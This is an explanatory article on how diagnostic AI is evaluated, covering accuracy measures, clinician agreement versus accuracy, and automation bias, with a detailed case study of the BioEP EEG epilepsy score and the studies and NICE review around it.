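# AI support for medical diagnosis: accuracy, consistency between clinicians and the risks of reliance

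## How diagnostic AI is tested, and why agreement is not accuracy

Diagnostic AI is software that estimates what is wrong with a patient from data such as an X-ray, a heart tracing or a written history. Most of it relies on machine learning, in which a program learns from thousands of diagnosed cases which patterns go with each diagnosis. Radiology, the specialty that interprets medical images, has adopted far more of it than the rest of medicine. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025 and found that 1,059 of the 1,357 were for radiology.

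In most uses, a clinician still makes the diagnosis, weighing the software's output against her own view. This makes the software hard to evaluate. A program can be very accurate on its own without helping the doctors who consult it, because they ignore or misread its output. It can also make doctors agree more often without making their diagnoses more accurate, and a hospital that tracked only disagreement would mistake this for progress.

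### Outputs and roles

The simplest output is a number. It may be a probability that the patient has a named condition, or a risk score such as BioEP, which software computes from an EEG (electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp) to estimate a person's susceptibility to seizures. Other programs mark the picture: qXR-Detect, from the company Qure.ai, draws boxes around suspicious regions of a chest X-ray, according to DAIC's *Qure.ai's Chest X-Ray Reporting Tool Receives Additional FDA Clearances* (2026). A newer kind writes. Hall (2026) described First Read, a program from the company Aidoc that drafts the report on a chest X-ray for a radiologist to approve. (The FDA has given First Read a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up its review and is not yet permission to sell.)

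Hospitals can use these outputs in three ways. The most common is as advice that the clinician sees before settling the diagnosis. Software can also sort the queue so that urgent cases come up first. The Radify system does this for collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, and takes three seconds on average to alert staff, according to AuntMinnie's *Envisionit receives FDA clearance for Radify system*. Finally, software can replace a reader, either by deciding some cases without a clinician or by taking the place of one of two clinicians who would otherwise both review the case. This last use is still the exception in the United States, where the tools that the FDA has approved for clinical decisions do not usually act on their own, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

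Researchers who study medical tests in general use similar terms, but they define "triage" differently from radiologists. In *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for designing accuracy studies, an "add-on" test follows an existing test to improve accuracy, a "replacement" test takes the existing test's place, and a "triage" test decides which patients get the existing test at all. Radiologists use "triage" to mean sorting the queue, which changes when somebody reads a scan but not whether it is read. The software's role affects how much harm a missed finding does. If the software misses a collapsed lung while sorting the queue, the patient waits longer than they should, but a radiologist still reads the scan. If it misses the same collapse while replacing the radiologist, nobody finds it. If it only advises a clinician, the harm depends on what the clinician does with the advice, which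 testing the software alone cannot show.

### The basic measures

*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review, includes a study of a glaucoma program that researchers tried in Australian general practice, on 277 people with usable images. The program's *sensitivity* was 65%, meaning it flagged 65 of every 100 people who had the condition. Its *specificity* was 94.6%, meaning it cleared about 95 of every 100 who did not. Both figures depend on where the developers set the threshold for a flag. With a lower threshold, the program catches more disease but also raises more false alarms.

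*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. The glaucoma program reached 0.80, which means it would rank four out of five such pairs correctly. In the same review, a melanoma app used in Swedish primary care reached 0.960.

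To estimate a patient's risk from a test result, a doctor needs the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which the result multiplies the odds of disease, because none of these numbers gives that risk directly. For a flag from the glaucoma program, the ratio is 65% divided by 5.4% (the share of healthy people whom the program flags), or about 12. A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. A flag raises these to 12 to 9, which is a probability of 57%. If the program does not flag him, the ratio is 35% divided by 94.6%, or 0.37, and his risk falls to 4%. The same flag raises a 2% risk to only about 20%, so a clinician who reads every flag as "probably glaucoma" will be wrong about most of her flagged low-risk patients.

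*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a program gives each of a hundred people a 30% risk, about thirty of them should have the condition. A program can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. If all of a well-calibrated program's scores were halved, every pair of patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change, but about 30% of the people now given a 15% risk would have the condition. The halved scores would work just as well for ordering a queue, but they would mislead a doctor who read them as the patient's actual risk.

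All of this requires a source of correct answers, called the *reference standard*. For a person who may have epilepsy, it could be whether they have further seizures in the following years. Many conditions have no such clear standard. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the condition. A patient whose disease everyone missed never has the test and is recorded as healthy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five specialists to judge each case, averaged their five probabilities, and counted a condition as present when the average passed 50%. They acknowledge that "accuracy" in their work means agreement with this panel.

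Using an expert panel as the reference standard is reasonable, but it means that some published accuracy figures measure agreement with the panel. Readers should therefore want to know how the panel worked, though they often can't find out. The usual checklist for reporting accuracy studies is STARD, which Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) extended to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *The LEADING guideline*, written specifically for expert-panel diagnosis, describes STARD and related guidelines as insufficient for reporting how experts reached their diagnosis.

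*Kappa* measures how much raters agree beyond chance, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. If two doctors each call 30 of the same 100 scans abnormal, they would agree on about 58 scans by labelling at random in those proportions. If they actually agree on 80, they have 22 agreements above chance out of a possible 42, which gives a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can raise kappa by talking to each other. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), four screeners discussed their disagreements over which studies to keep until their kappa (in Fleiss's version, for more than two raters) passed 0.8. By then they were applying the criteria alike, but kappa would have been just as high if they had all misunderstood a criterion in the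 same way.

### The ladder of evidence

In 1991 Fryback and Thornbury ordered studies of medical imaging by how directly they address patient care, from whether the machine works to whether it is worth the money to society. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to AI products. Most of the evidence on software that advises clinicians comes from four kinds of study.

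The cheapest test runs the *software alone* on stored cases and compares its output with the reference standard. This shows whether the output is informative, at least for patients like those in the stored cases. Performance is often worse on data from elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 535 deep-learning studies, of which only 31% used data from outside the original source. Where a direct comparison was possible, performance on outside data fell by 6% on average, and by 44% in the worst case.

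In a *reader study*, clinicians judge stored cases with and without the AI. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of such studies in cancer imaging, in which readers' sensitivity rose from 0.67 to 0.79 with AI and their specificity from 0.82 to 0.87. A change of threshold alone could not have improved both. However, half of those studies raised concerns about bias, and many used sets of images with far more cancers in them than a clinic would see. Doctors read differently when they know that one scan in three holds a tumour than when they expect one in 200. Another limitation is that the readings don't affect any patient's care. Clinicians who read the same scan twice may also remember it, so careful studies vary the order and leave a "washout" gap of some weeks between readings.

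Reader studies are also poor at showing *why* a score changed. The clinicians may have weighed the output sensibly, or they may have copied it. A *belief-updating study* asks the clinician for a probability, shows her the output, and asks again. Researchers can then compare how much her estimate changed with how much it should have changed, given the likelihood ratio. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the benefit of AI help as the value of what the output adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. The added value can be small even when the software is excellent. If the radiologist and the program have both detected the same shadow on the same X-ray, the output adds little to what she knows, and she makes a mistake if she counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that when the AI output comes second, as it does in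 this design, researchers can't separate its effect from that of looking at the case again.

Only a *randomised trial with patient outcomes* can show that patients benefit. Researchers randomly assign patients or clinics to have the AI or not, then count outcomes such as deaths, strokes, hospital admissions or days lived with a disability. Many trials count only diagnoses. In one trial in the primary-care review, AI that read heart tracings raised new diagnoses of low ejection fraction (a heart that pumps out too little of its blood at each beat) from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In another, software that searched health records for signs of dementia produced no more diagnoses than usual care (10.3% against 12.4%), but the figure rose to 15.4% when the researchers combined it with a questionnaire for patients. These trials are fairly strong evidence because they tested the AI with clinicians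 making real decisions, but an extra diagnosis helps a patient only if it is correct and leads to effective care.

Such trials take years and large numbers of people, and a null result doesn't show whether the software, the doctors or the treatment was at fault. The cheaper studies therefore remain useful even after a trial, for finding out which of these failed.

Very few trials so far have measured patient outcomes. Antonissen and colleagues looked at 173 radiology products on the European market in March 2023 and found no peer-reviewed paper for 34% of them. Of the papers they added since their group's 2020 count, 57% tested the accuracy of the software alone, and about 24% examined effects on clinicians' decisions, patients or costs. None of the 21 studies that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes. Nor did any of the 20 in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical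 Decision Support*, although one of those had enrolled 30,405 people. Abulibdeh and colleagues found patient-outcome trials for three of their 1,357 devices. They may have missed some, because they relied on links in FDA documents and automated searches, but even 30 devices would be about 2% of the total.

### Bias and spread: a worked example

Suppose now that a tool does make clinicians agree more. Whether this is good news depends on a piece of arithmetic that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein popularised in their 2021 book *Noise*, and that Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply to cancer doctors:

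mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average amount by which clinicians as a group estimate too high or too low. Noise is the scatter of their judgements around the group's average, and noise² is the variance. Scatter can arise because one doctor habitually gives higher estimates than her colleagues, another judges one type of case differently from the others, and a third is tired.

Five clinicians see the same patient and put his risk at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80%. The true rate among patients like him is 30%. The clinicians' average is 50%, which is 20 points too high, so the squared bias is 400. Their estimates are 30, 15, 0, 15 and 30 points from their own average, and the mean of the squares of these distances, the variance, is 450. The total error is the сum of the squared bias and the variance, 850. All five clinicians then see an AI score, and each moves halfway towards it.

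| | The five estimates (%) | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 50 | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| AI score of 50% | 35, 42.5, 50, 57.5, 65 | 50 | 400 | 112.5 | 512.5 |
| AI score of 80% | 50, 57.5, 65, 72.5, 80 | 65 | 1,225 | 112.5 | 1,337.5 |

Agreement improves equally in both AI rows, with the variance dropping to a quarter, but the error falls by two fifths in one row and rises by more than half in the other. Measuring only the spread between clinicians would not distinguish the two cases. The break-even point in this example is an AI score of about 64%, above which the group would have done better without AI.

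I think most statisticians would agree that the row with the 50% score is more instructive, because the AI is wrong there too.

The software's score of 50% is 20 points too high, as the clinicians' estimates are on average, so it helps only by pulling outlying estimates toward that average. It makes the clinician who said 35% less accurate, moving that estimate from 5 points off to 12.5. If the hospital averaged the five opinions, the squared error would be 400 with or without the software, because averaging already removes the scatter. Greater consistency therefore helps most when a patient sees only one doctor, assigned by chance.

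Most patients are in that position, so it is a mistake to say that random errors "cancel out". Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, give the example of referrals for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. If some doctors refer too many people and others too few, the overall rate may look about right even though some patients have an unnecessary procedure and others miss one they need.

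*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) suggests that AI could help medicine by removing noise. It also warns that developers mostly train models to mimic clinicians' decisions, so the models may repeat the clinicians' mistakes. A model trained on the five clinicians in the table would return about 50%, which would reduce the variance but leave the bias unchanged.

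Doctors can share an AI tool without coming to share its mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, AI help during the task raised individual accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5% and cut a score for shared errors from 47 to 26. The accuracy of majority votes rose more, from 70.5% to 82.6%. Perhaps the AI corrected some misconceptions that participants already shared. These are averages over all cases, though, and the worry is mainly that when the AI is wrong, doctors will repeat its mistake and a second opinion will be of little use.

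Agreement with the software also differs from agreement between doctors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI for blood clots in the lungs, found that radiologists disagreed with the software much less over time but still varied substantially from one to another.

### Three things called "less uncertainty"

People often say AI makes clinicians less uncertain, which could refer to any of three measurements that can move in opposite directions. The first is how confident the doctor says she is. The second is how far her probability estimate is from 50%, since an estimate of 5% or 95% comes closer to settling the question than one of 40%. The third is the spread of estimates between clinicians. In the table, an AI score of 50% halves the spread but moves four of the five clinicians closer to 50%. The group therefore looks more certain, although most of its members are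 less certain by the second measure. Their stated confidence could rise or fall. A doctor can be quite sure that 50% is the right figure, and become more sure when the AI gives the same one.

Good evidence can make a doctor less certain of a diagnosis. Suppose 300 patients each have a 20% risk of a condition, and 60 of them have it. A test flags 100 patients, of whom 45 have the condition, and clears 200, of whom 15 have it. The risk for a flagged patient rises from 20% to 45%, which is close to even odds, so the doctor has good reason to be less sure whether that patient has the condition. The result is still useful, because a doctor who might have sent the patient home at 20% will probably investigate at 45%. The risk for a cleared patient falls to 7.5%, and across all 300 patients the test reduces uncertainty on average. A study that judged the test by whether doctors became more certain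 about each patient would mark it down for its most useful results.

The spread between clinicians need not shrink either. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey of neurosurgeons who estimated the chance that a patient with a severe brain injury would recover function within six months. Surgeons without a prognostic estimate gave a median of 20%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 10 to 40%. Surgeons with the estimate gave a median of 30%, and the middle half ranged from 10 to 50%. Their answers were closer to 50% and, if anything, more spread out. Whether they were also more accurate depends on how many such patients recover, which the median and spread don't show.

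### Too much weight, or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different answer. *Automation neglect* is the tendency to give the output less weight than its accuracy deserves. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, told Radiology Today that radiologists show both at different times.

Agarwal and colleagues turn the two terms into numbers, with a formula that they take from the economist David Grether:

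log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output) + *d* × log(the clinician's own odds)

The likelihood ratio here must measure what the output adds to the clinician's own information. If *b* and *d* are both 1, she updates exactly as probability theory requires. If *b* is larger than *d*, she gives the output too much weight relative to her own judgment, which is automation bias. If *b* is smaller, she gives it too little, which is automation neglect. For the earlier patient at 20%, whose flag should raise the probability to 45%, a clinician with *d* at 1 reaches 31% if her *b* is 0.5 and 60% if it is 1.5.

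An older definition of automation bias is based on errors rather than weights. Clinicians make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes this definition from Mosier and colleagues, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* applies it to clinical software.

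The two definitions can give different results for the same person. No program is always right, so a clinician who gave its output exactly the weight it deserved would still make some mistakes by following it. A count of her errors would make her look biased, though *b* and *d* would not. This matters for experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice to see who follows it. If all the advice is wrong, a clinician who habitually ignores the program scores best, and the experiment can't detect her neglect unless it also includes correct advice.

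## An EEG score for people who may have had a first seizure

A person who collapses and shakes may have had an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a nonepileptic attack, which resembles a seizure but has psychological causes. Epilepsy is a lasting tendency to have seizures, so the specialist at a first-seizure clinic has to judge both what happened and whether it is likely to happen again. She rarely sees the event, so she depends on the patient, who may remember nothing, and on witnesses, who describe it from memory weeks later. *How accurate are witnesses of first suspected seizures in recalling semiology* (Noble, Lane and New, 2025) reports that the median wait in countries such as the UK is seven weeks, although guidelines recommend two.

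### Why a normal EEG settles little

If the history suggests epilepsy, the specialist will usually consider an EEG. The people who read it look for a seizure in progress or, much more often, for interictal epileptiform discharges, the brief abnormal waves that some people with epilepsy produce between seizures. NICE's *Software with artificial intelligence (AI)-derived algorithms to help interpret electroencephalograms (EEGs)* (2026) describes how each finding affects the diagnosis. (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the National Health Service in England on which technologies to fund.) A recorded seizure can establish the diagnosis but is rare. Discharges support the diagnosis, and a normal recording provides little evidence for or against it.

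A routine EEG records perhaps twenty minutes of brain activity, but a person with epilepsy may have a discharge only a few times a day. Discharges therefore appear in only a minority of EEGs, as *EEG biomarker candidates for the identification of epilepsy* points out, and their absence is weak evidence against epilepsy.

A rough calculation shows that an EEG without discharges is only weak evidence against epilepsy. About 125,000 people a year in the UK go to first-seizure clinics with suspected epilepsy, and 40,000 of them (32%) are diagnosed with it, according to the Health Research Authority's *PRISTINE*, the public summary of a study at a clinic in Wolverhampton. Suppose that a third of the people with epilepsy show discharges on their first EEG and that nobody else does. Of every 1,000 people referred, 320 have epilepsy, and 107 of those show discharges. Of the 893 people without discharges,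 213 have epilepsy. Their risk has fallen only from 32% to 24%, so it would still be clearly wrong to send them all home or to treat them all.

### How BioEP turns a normal recording into a score

Neuronostics, a company in Bristol, developed BioEP for these 893 people. A clinician uploads the recording and receives a report within 15 minutes, according to Neuronostics' *BioEP*. The software measures ordinary background activity rather than searching for discharges that the human readers missed. It is based on the theory that activity in different parts of a seizure-prone brain synchronizes too easily.

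Tait, Staniaszek and colleagues (2024) give the fullest public account of the method in *Estimating the likelihood of epilepsy from clinically noncontributory electroencephalograms using computational analysis*. Their program splits 20 minutes of recording from 19 electrodes into 20-second pieces. It calculates eight numbers for each piece, then takes the median of each number across all the pieces, so a blink or a cough in one piece has little effect.

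Two of the eight numbers describe the alpha rhythm, a wave of 8 to 13 cycles a second that is strongest at the back of the head in a resting person. One is this wave's peak frequency, and the other is the share of the signal's power that lies towards its faster end.

The next four treat the electrodes as a network. For each pair of electrodes, the program measures how steadily their slower waves (6 to 9 cycles a second) keep in step, and uses this as the strength of the link between them. From these links it calculates how connected the electrodes are on average, how much this varies between them, how closely an electrode's neighbours are linked to one another, and how short the routes across the network are.

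The last two numbers come from a simulation that represents each electrode as a group of oscillators and connects the groups as strongly as the patient's own recording suggests. The simulation then strengthens all the connections together until the oscillators synchronise, which is the model's equivalent of a seizure. A network that synchronises at a low overall connection strength is more seizure-prone. A similar test on single electrodes identifies the one most able to start a seizure. *A computational biomarker of idiopathic generalized epilepsy from resting state EEG* (Schmidt, Woldman and colleagues, 2016) proposed an earlier marker of this kind.

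A classifier then combines the eight numbers, after they have been corrected for age, sex, other illnesses and anti-seizure medication. Tait and colleagues trained it on people whose doctors had already reached a final diagnosis. Those with epilepsy tended to have stronger and more unequal links, shorter routes, and a lower synchronising point.

BioEP estimates *whether* someone has epilepsy, and a person with a high score might go for years without another seizure. Forecasting *when* a seizure will come is a separate problem. Many patients' seizures follow personal cycles of a day, a week or longer, which researchers found through monitoring that lasted far longer than a clinic visit. A forecast could help someone decide whether to swim alone this week, while BioEP's estimate is relevant to whether they should start daily medication, perhaps for years.

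BioEP's classifier was trained to recognise a diagnosis of epilepsy, and its comparison group included people who had fainted and never had a seizure. A clinician who is already sure that the event was a seizure may instead want to know whether the person will have another. The Health Research Authority's *PRAFUS (prospective)* puts that chance at around half and notes that nobody can yet reliably predict who will be affected. A score that separates epilepsy from fainting may be much worse at predicting who will have another seizure after a first.

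### From 61% and 75% to an individual patient

Tait and colleagues collected 814 EEGs from 648 adults at eight NHS sites. They kept the 281 people who had a recording without diagnostic features and a final diagnosis that had been stable for at least a year. Of these, 129 had epilepsy and 152 had a different diagnosis. The hospitals' specialists had reported 192 of the recordings as normal and the other 89 as abnormal in ways that didn't point to epilepsy, such as changes after a stroke.

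For the normal recordings, the classifier had a sensitivity of 61%, a specificity of 75% and an AUROC of 0.72, which are the figures usually quoted for BioEP. For the abnormal recordings, the AUROC was 0.65. The diagnostic odds ratio (the likelihood ratio of a high score divided by that of a low one) was 4.64 for the normal recordings, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.47 to 8.71, and 2.48 for the abnormal ones, with an interval from 0.94 to 6.51. A ratio of 1 would mean that the score carried no information, so the study doesn't rule out that BioEP is useless for people with abnormal recordings, who are nearly a third of those with an unhelpful EEG.

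The result for normal EEGs is unlikely to be luck. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses at random and retrained the classifier 100 times. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 68% with the real diagnoses and never rose above 58.8% with the shuffled ones. A classifier that used only age, sex, medication and other illnesses reached 57.6%. The team tested each patient with a model trained without that patient's data. But the training data included other patients from the same hospitals, and Tait and colleagues call for a test at a site that contributed nothing to the training. The study also excluded people whose diagnosis remained unsettled, although a clinic would particularly want help with them. Two of the authors, Wessel Woldman and John Terry, founded Neuronostics and own shares in it, and three others work there.

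If these figures are accurate, the likelihood ratio is 61% divided by 25%, or about 2.4, for a high score and 39% divided by 75%, or 0.52, for a low score. A patient at the clinic's average risk of 32% has odds of 0.47 to 1. A high score raises the odds to 1.15, a probability of 53%, and a low score reduces them to 0.24, a probability of 20%.

| Risk before the score | After a high score | After a low score |
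|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5% |
| 32% | 53% | 20% |
| 50% | 71% | 34% |
| 80% | 91% | 68% |

In the 32% row, a patient with a high score has a close to even chance of having epilepsy. One in five patients with a low score has it, so no careful doctor would discharge someone on that basis without further thought. The 32% figure is the risk for everyone referred. If the risk after a normal EEG is 24%, as in the example above, a high score raises it to 43% and a low score reduces it to 14%. The score might change a decision that was already close, such as whether to treat a patient at 50% whose doctor would treat at 70%, but it would rarely settle a diagnosis by itself.

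BioEP's underlying score is continuous, so splitting it into "high" and "low" loses information. An extremely high score probably has a likelihood ratio above 2.4, but a clinician could rely on this only after someone calibrates the scores, which Tait and colleagues list among the remaining steps. The calculation also assumes that the score is independent of what the clinician already knows. The study excluded recordings with visible discharges, so BioEP doesn't merely repeat the EEG report, but it may partly repeat the patient's history. If the patients with high scores are mostly those whose histories already suggest epilepsy, the score deserves less weight than the table gives it.

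### PRISTINE: one clinic, 87 patients

A belief-updating study can test whether a clinician would use such a modest result well, and Neuronostics sponsored one, called PRISTINE. It ran at the first-seizure clinic of the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust, where patients see a consultant nurse for the epilepsies (a senior specialist nurse). The nurse was to rate the chance of another epileptic seizure from the history, the standard EEG and any other tests, then rate it again after seeing the BioEP report. The patients otherwise had their normal care.

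The study had three planned primary outcomes, according to its registry entry, which Syfrah (2023) reproduces. The first was the rating, given both on a seven-category scale and as a mark on a 100-millimetre line, from which the team would calculate an implied likelihood ratio for each patient. The second was the number of further investigations and referrals over a year. The third was the number of decisions to start or defer anti-seizure medication.

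The implied likelihood ratio is the most useful of these. If the nurse's estimate goes from 30% to 60% after a high score, the odds have risen from 0.43 to 1.5, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The accuracy study supports a ratio of about 2.4, so the nurse would have given the score too much weight. A move from 30% to 35% implies a ratio of only 1.26, which would be too little weight. With 87 such ratios, we could tell whether this nurse gave the score too much weight, too little, or about the right amount on average but inconsistently from patient to patient.

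Woldman, Tittensor and colleagues presented the results in *Measuring the Impact on Clinical Confidence of a Diagnostic Decision Support Tool* at the American Epilepsy Society's meeting in December 2024. All 91 patients they asked to take part agreed, but four later withdrew, leaving 87, with a mean age of 43. The public abstract has one sentence on the finding: the nurse reported a generally positive attitude to the score, as measured by self-reported confidence. It doesn't give the size or spread of the belief changes, the implied likelihood ratios, or the number of patients whose rating changed.

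NICE also reviewed a 2024 preprint on BioEP by Phil Tittensor (the abstract's second author) and colleagues. NICE says that two reviewers rated the chance of a second seizure, and that the study collected no data on final diagnosis, treatment or follow-up. NICE therefore had no evidence on two of the three outcomes in the registry entry.

A positive attitude is weak evidence for a diagnostic tool. For a patient at 32%, a high score ought to make the nurse *less* sure of the diagnosis. If the nurse's confidence rose anyway, the nurse may have thought the score was more conclusive than it is, or may just have liked having a second opinion. Both explanations are consistent with the abstract.

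The seven-category scale may have been too coarse to show real changes in clinicians' estimates. It ran from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely", as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's likelihood scale, whose middle category covers 33% to 66%. If PRISTINE's categories were about as wide, a clinician who correctly moved from 35% to 57% would have ticked the same box twice. The 100-millimetre line would have shown this change, which makes the absence of its results more frustrating.

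Four of the abstract's eleven authors worked for Neuronostics, including Woldman, who presented it. Its acknowledged funding, though, came from a charity and a public research council. Company involvement is normal in early studies, but it matters more than usual here because the reported outcome is a clinician's opinion of the product, and that clinician knew what the study was for.

### Why one or two raters cannot show consistency

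PRISTINE could at best show how one or two people respond to a score. It couldn't show whether BioEP makes clinicians more consistent with each other, because that requires several clinicians, rather than one, to judge the *same* patient with and without the score. The nurse's two ratings don't measure how consistent the nurse was either, because new information arrived between them.

Two raters are only slightly better than one. If they divided the patients between them, there are still no ratings of the same patient to compare. If both rated everyone, the result describes only the difference between those two people. One may tend to give higher estimates than the other, and we want to know how much clinicians in general vary in this way. If we assume this tendency is normally distributed across clinicians, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from a little under half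 the observed value to about 32 times it. With twenty raters, the interval runs from about three quarters of the observed value to one and a half times it. Adding patients doesn't help, because the estimate is limited by the number of clinicians.

*Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts* (Nascimento, McLaren and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently specialists diagnose epilepsy. Twenty epilepsy specialists read the same 50 case histories, with EEG and scan findings if they asked for them, and did so again at least 30 days later. Two specialists gave different diagnoses for the same case 26% of the time, and a single specialist reversed their own diagnosis 16% of the time. The study didn't involve a risk score, but someone could repeat it with BioEP reports for half the cases to see whether specialists disagree less often.

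Disagreement between clinicians might not fall, even if everybody used the score perfectly. Suppose one clinician puts a patient at 20% and another puts him at 50%. Both see a high score and correctly multiply their odds by 2.4. They end at 38% and 71%, slightly further apart than before. Evidence of a fixed strength multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so their original disagreement remains. If their estimates instead ended up close together, the clinicians would probably be treating the score as an answer and moving towards it, as the five clinicians in the earlier example did.

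Unlike PRISTINE, an earlier survey on a related decision included raters. Samuel Terman and colleagues asked 346 neurologists to estimate the risk that seizures would return if a patient stopped taking medication, and then showed them the risk from a statistical calculator. For one hypothetical patient, the neurologists' own estimates ranged from 5% to 100%. That range depends only on the lowest and highest estimates, so it exaggerates the typical disagreement. Even so, some neurologists thought stopping medication was nearly safe while others thought seizures were certain to return, and a patient who saw only one of them would not have known that they disagreed.

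The calculated risks made the neurologists slightly less willing, on average, to stop the medication. That average could have shifted without the neurologists agreeing more closely with each other. The survey is therefore better evidence that neurologists' judgments are inconsistent than that calculated risks make them more consistent. The patients were also hypothetical, so there were no later seizures against which to check the neurologists' estimates.

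### Using the score to order a waiting list

A score too weak to settle a diagnosis can still help clinics decide who to test first. People with an inconclusive EEG often need another one, usually a longer recording or one during sleep, and clinics tend to schedule these in order of referral. *Prioritising follow-up for people with suspected epilepsy* (Shankar and Terry, 2026; cited by NICE as Charles et al.) compares simulated waiting lists in that order with lists ordered by a score based on BioEP's eight measures. The study used 196 normal first EEGs from six NHS sites in England.

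If the clinic had ordered a list of 40 people by the score instead of by referral date, it would have reached half of the people with epilepsy six follow-up EEGs sooner (95% confidence interval 4 to 7). Referral date presumably has little to do with who has epilepsy, so a list in date order should need about 20 EEGs to reach half of them, and the score would cut this to about 14. This seems a worthwhile gain for a calculation on a recording that the hospital already has. The other main result is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the yield of epilepsy diagnoses after half of the follow-up EEGs was higher by a median of 5%, with an interval from 4.9% to 10%. NICE's draft gives the improvement as 10%, the top of that interval.

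A score doesn't need to be as good for ordering a waiting list as for making a diagnosis. Only the ranking matters, so poor calibration does no harm, and everybody still gets the test. But people with epilepsy whose scores are low would wait longer than they do now. At a sensitivity of 61%, that is about four in ten of those with the condition. A clinic could limit the delay by setting a maximum waiting time, but that would reduce the gain from reordering. The study reordered old records, so it doesn't show that anyone would have been diagnosed or treated sooner. An earlier EEG helps little if the patient then waits months for the appointment where a doctor acts on the result.

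### CITADEL, the randomised trial

Neuronostics is also sponsoring a randomised trial, CITADEL, with a planned enrolment of 559 adults. It includes only people whose first EEG had no diagnostic features, the group BioEP is for. PRISTINE's published entry criteria had no such limit, so some of its patients may have had EEGs that already showed diagnostic features. In CITADEL, one group receives usual care and the other receives usual care plus the BioEP report. This comparison separates the effect of the score from the effect of a second look at the case, which PRISTINE could not do.

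The Health Research Authority's *CITADEL* describes a plan for one year of recruitment and two of follow-up, but recruitment has taken longer. The first patient joined in May 2024, and in April 2026 the registry entry, as Syfrah reproduces it, still listed both hospitals, in Truro and Wolverhampton, as recruiting. The entry gives December 2026 as the end of the study, but two years of follow-up for anyone who joined in early 2026 would last until 2028.

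The primary outcome is whether the clinician diagnoses epilepsy at baseline, meaning once she judges that she has enough information to decide. This measures a real clinical decision, which is an improvement on self-reported confidence, but it doesn't distinguish correct diagnoses from mistaken ones. If BioEP led clinicians to diagnose 20 more people who have epilepsy and 20 fewer who don't, the total number of epilepsy diagnoses would stay the same and the trial would show no effect on its main outcome. The trial would look like a success if BioEP only made clinicians more willing to diagnose epilepsy, because the total would rise.

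The secondary outcome, how well the score predicts a confirmed diagnosis after one and two years, only partly addresses this. It measures the score's accuracy, but the trial is meant to test clinicians who have seen the score. The trial is also unblinded, so a clinician who knows that a patient scored high may be more likely to interpret a later ambiguous episode as a seizure. The score will then seem to have predicted a diagnosis it helped produce. Having assessors who don't know the scores count later seizures in both groups would avoid this.

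### NICE's draft on five products

In June 2026 NICE published a draft assessment of BioEP and four other programs: encevis, NeuroCenter EEG, NeuroWorks and Persyst 15. The other four mark visible discharges to help people read EEGs faster, and all but NeuroWorks also mark seizures. None of the five can work without a clinician's review, according to NICE's *Final protocol*. The draft recommends more research on all five before the NHS funds them. Hospitals could still use them with money from research grants, the companies or other sources outside core NHS funding. The recommendation could still change before the final guidance, which NICE scheduled for 15 September 2026, after a second committee meeting on 15 July.

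People connected with BioEP took part in the process. NICE's *Diagnostics Advisory Committee (DAC) meeting minutes* (2026) list Tittensor among the clinical experts at the May meeting, and Terry and Woldman among the company representatives. All the experts and company representatives left before the committee agreed on the draft.

The evidence that the reading software saves time came from one small study, by Kural and colleagues in 2022, which used older versions of encevis and Persyst. The mean saving per EEG was less than one minute with encevis and less than two with Persyst. Readers without software took less than three minutes, so the relative saving may have been large. But NICE's clinical experts said that reviewing and reporting a routine EEG in the NHS usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, and that a physiologist looks at it first and then a consultant. Saving a minute or two on one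 part of that work would make little difference to the total. The experts expected larger savings from recordings that last for days, but the NHS does fewer of these. Software that doesn't connect to a hospital's existing EEG system could also add time.

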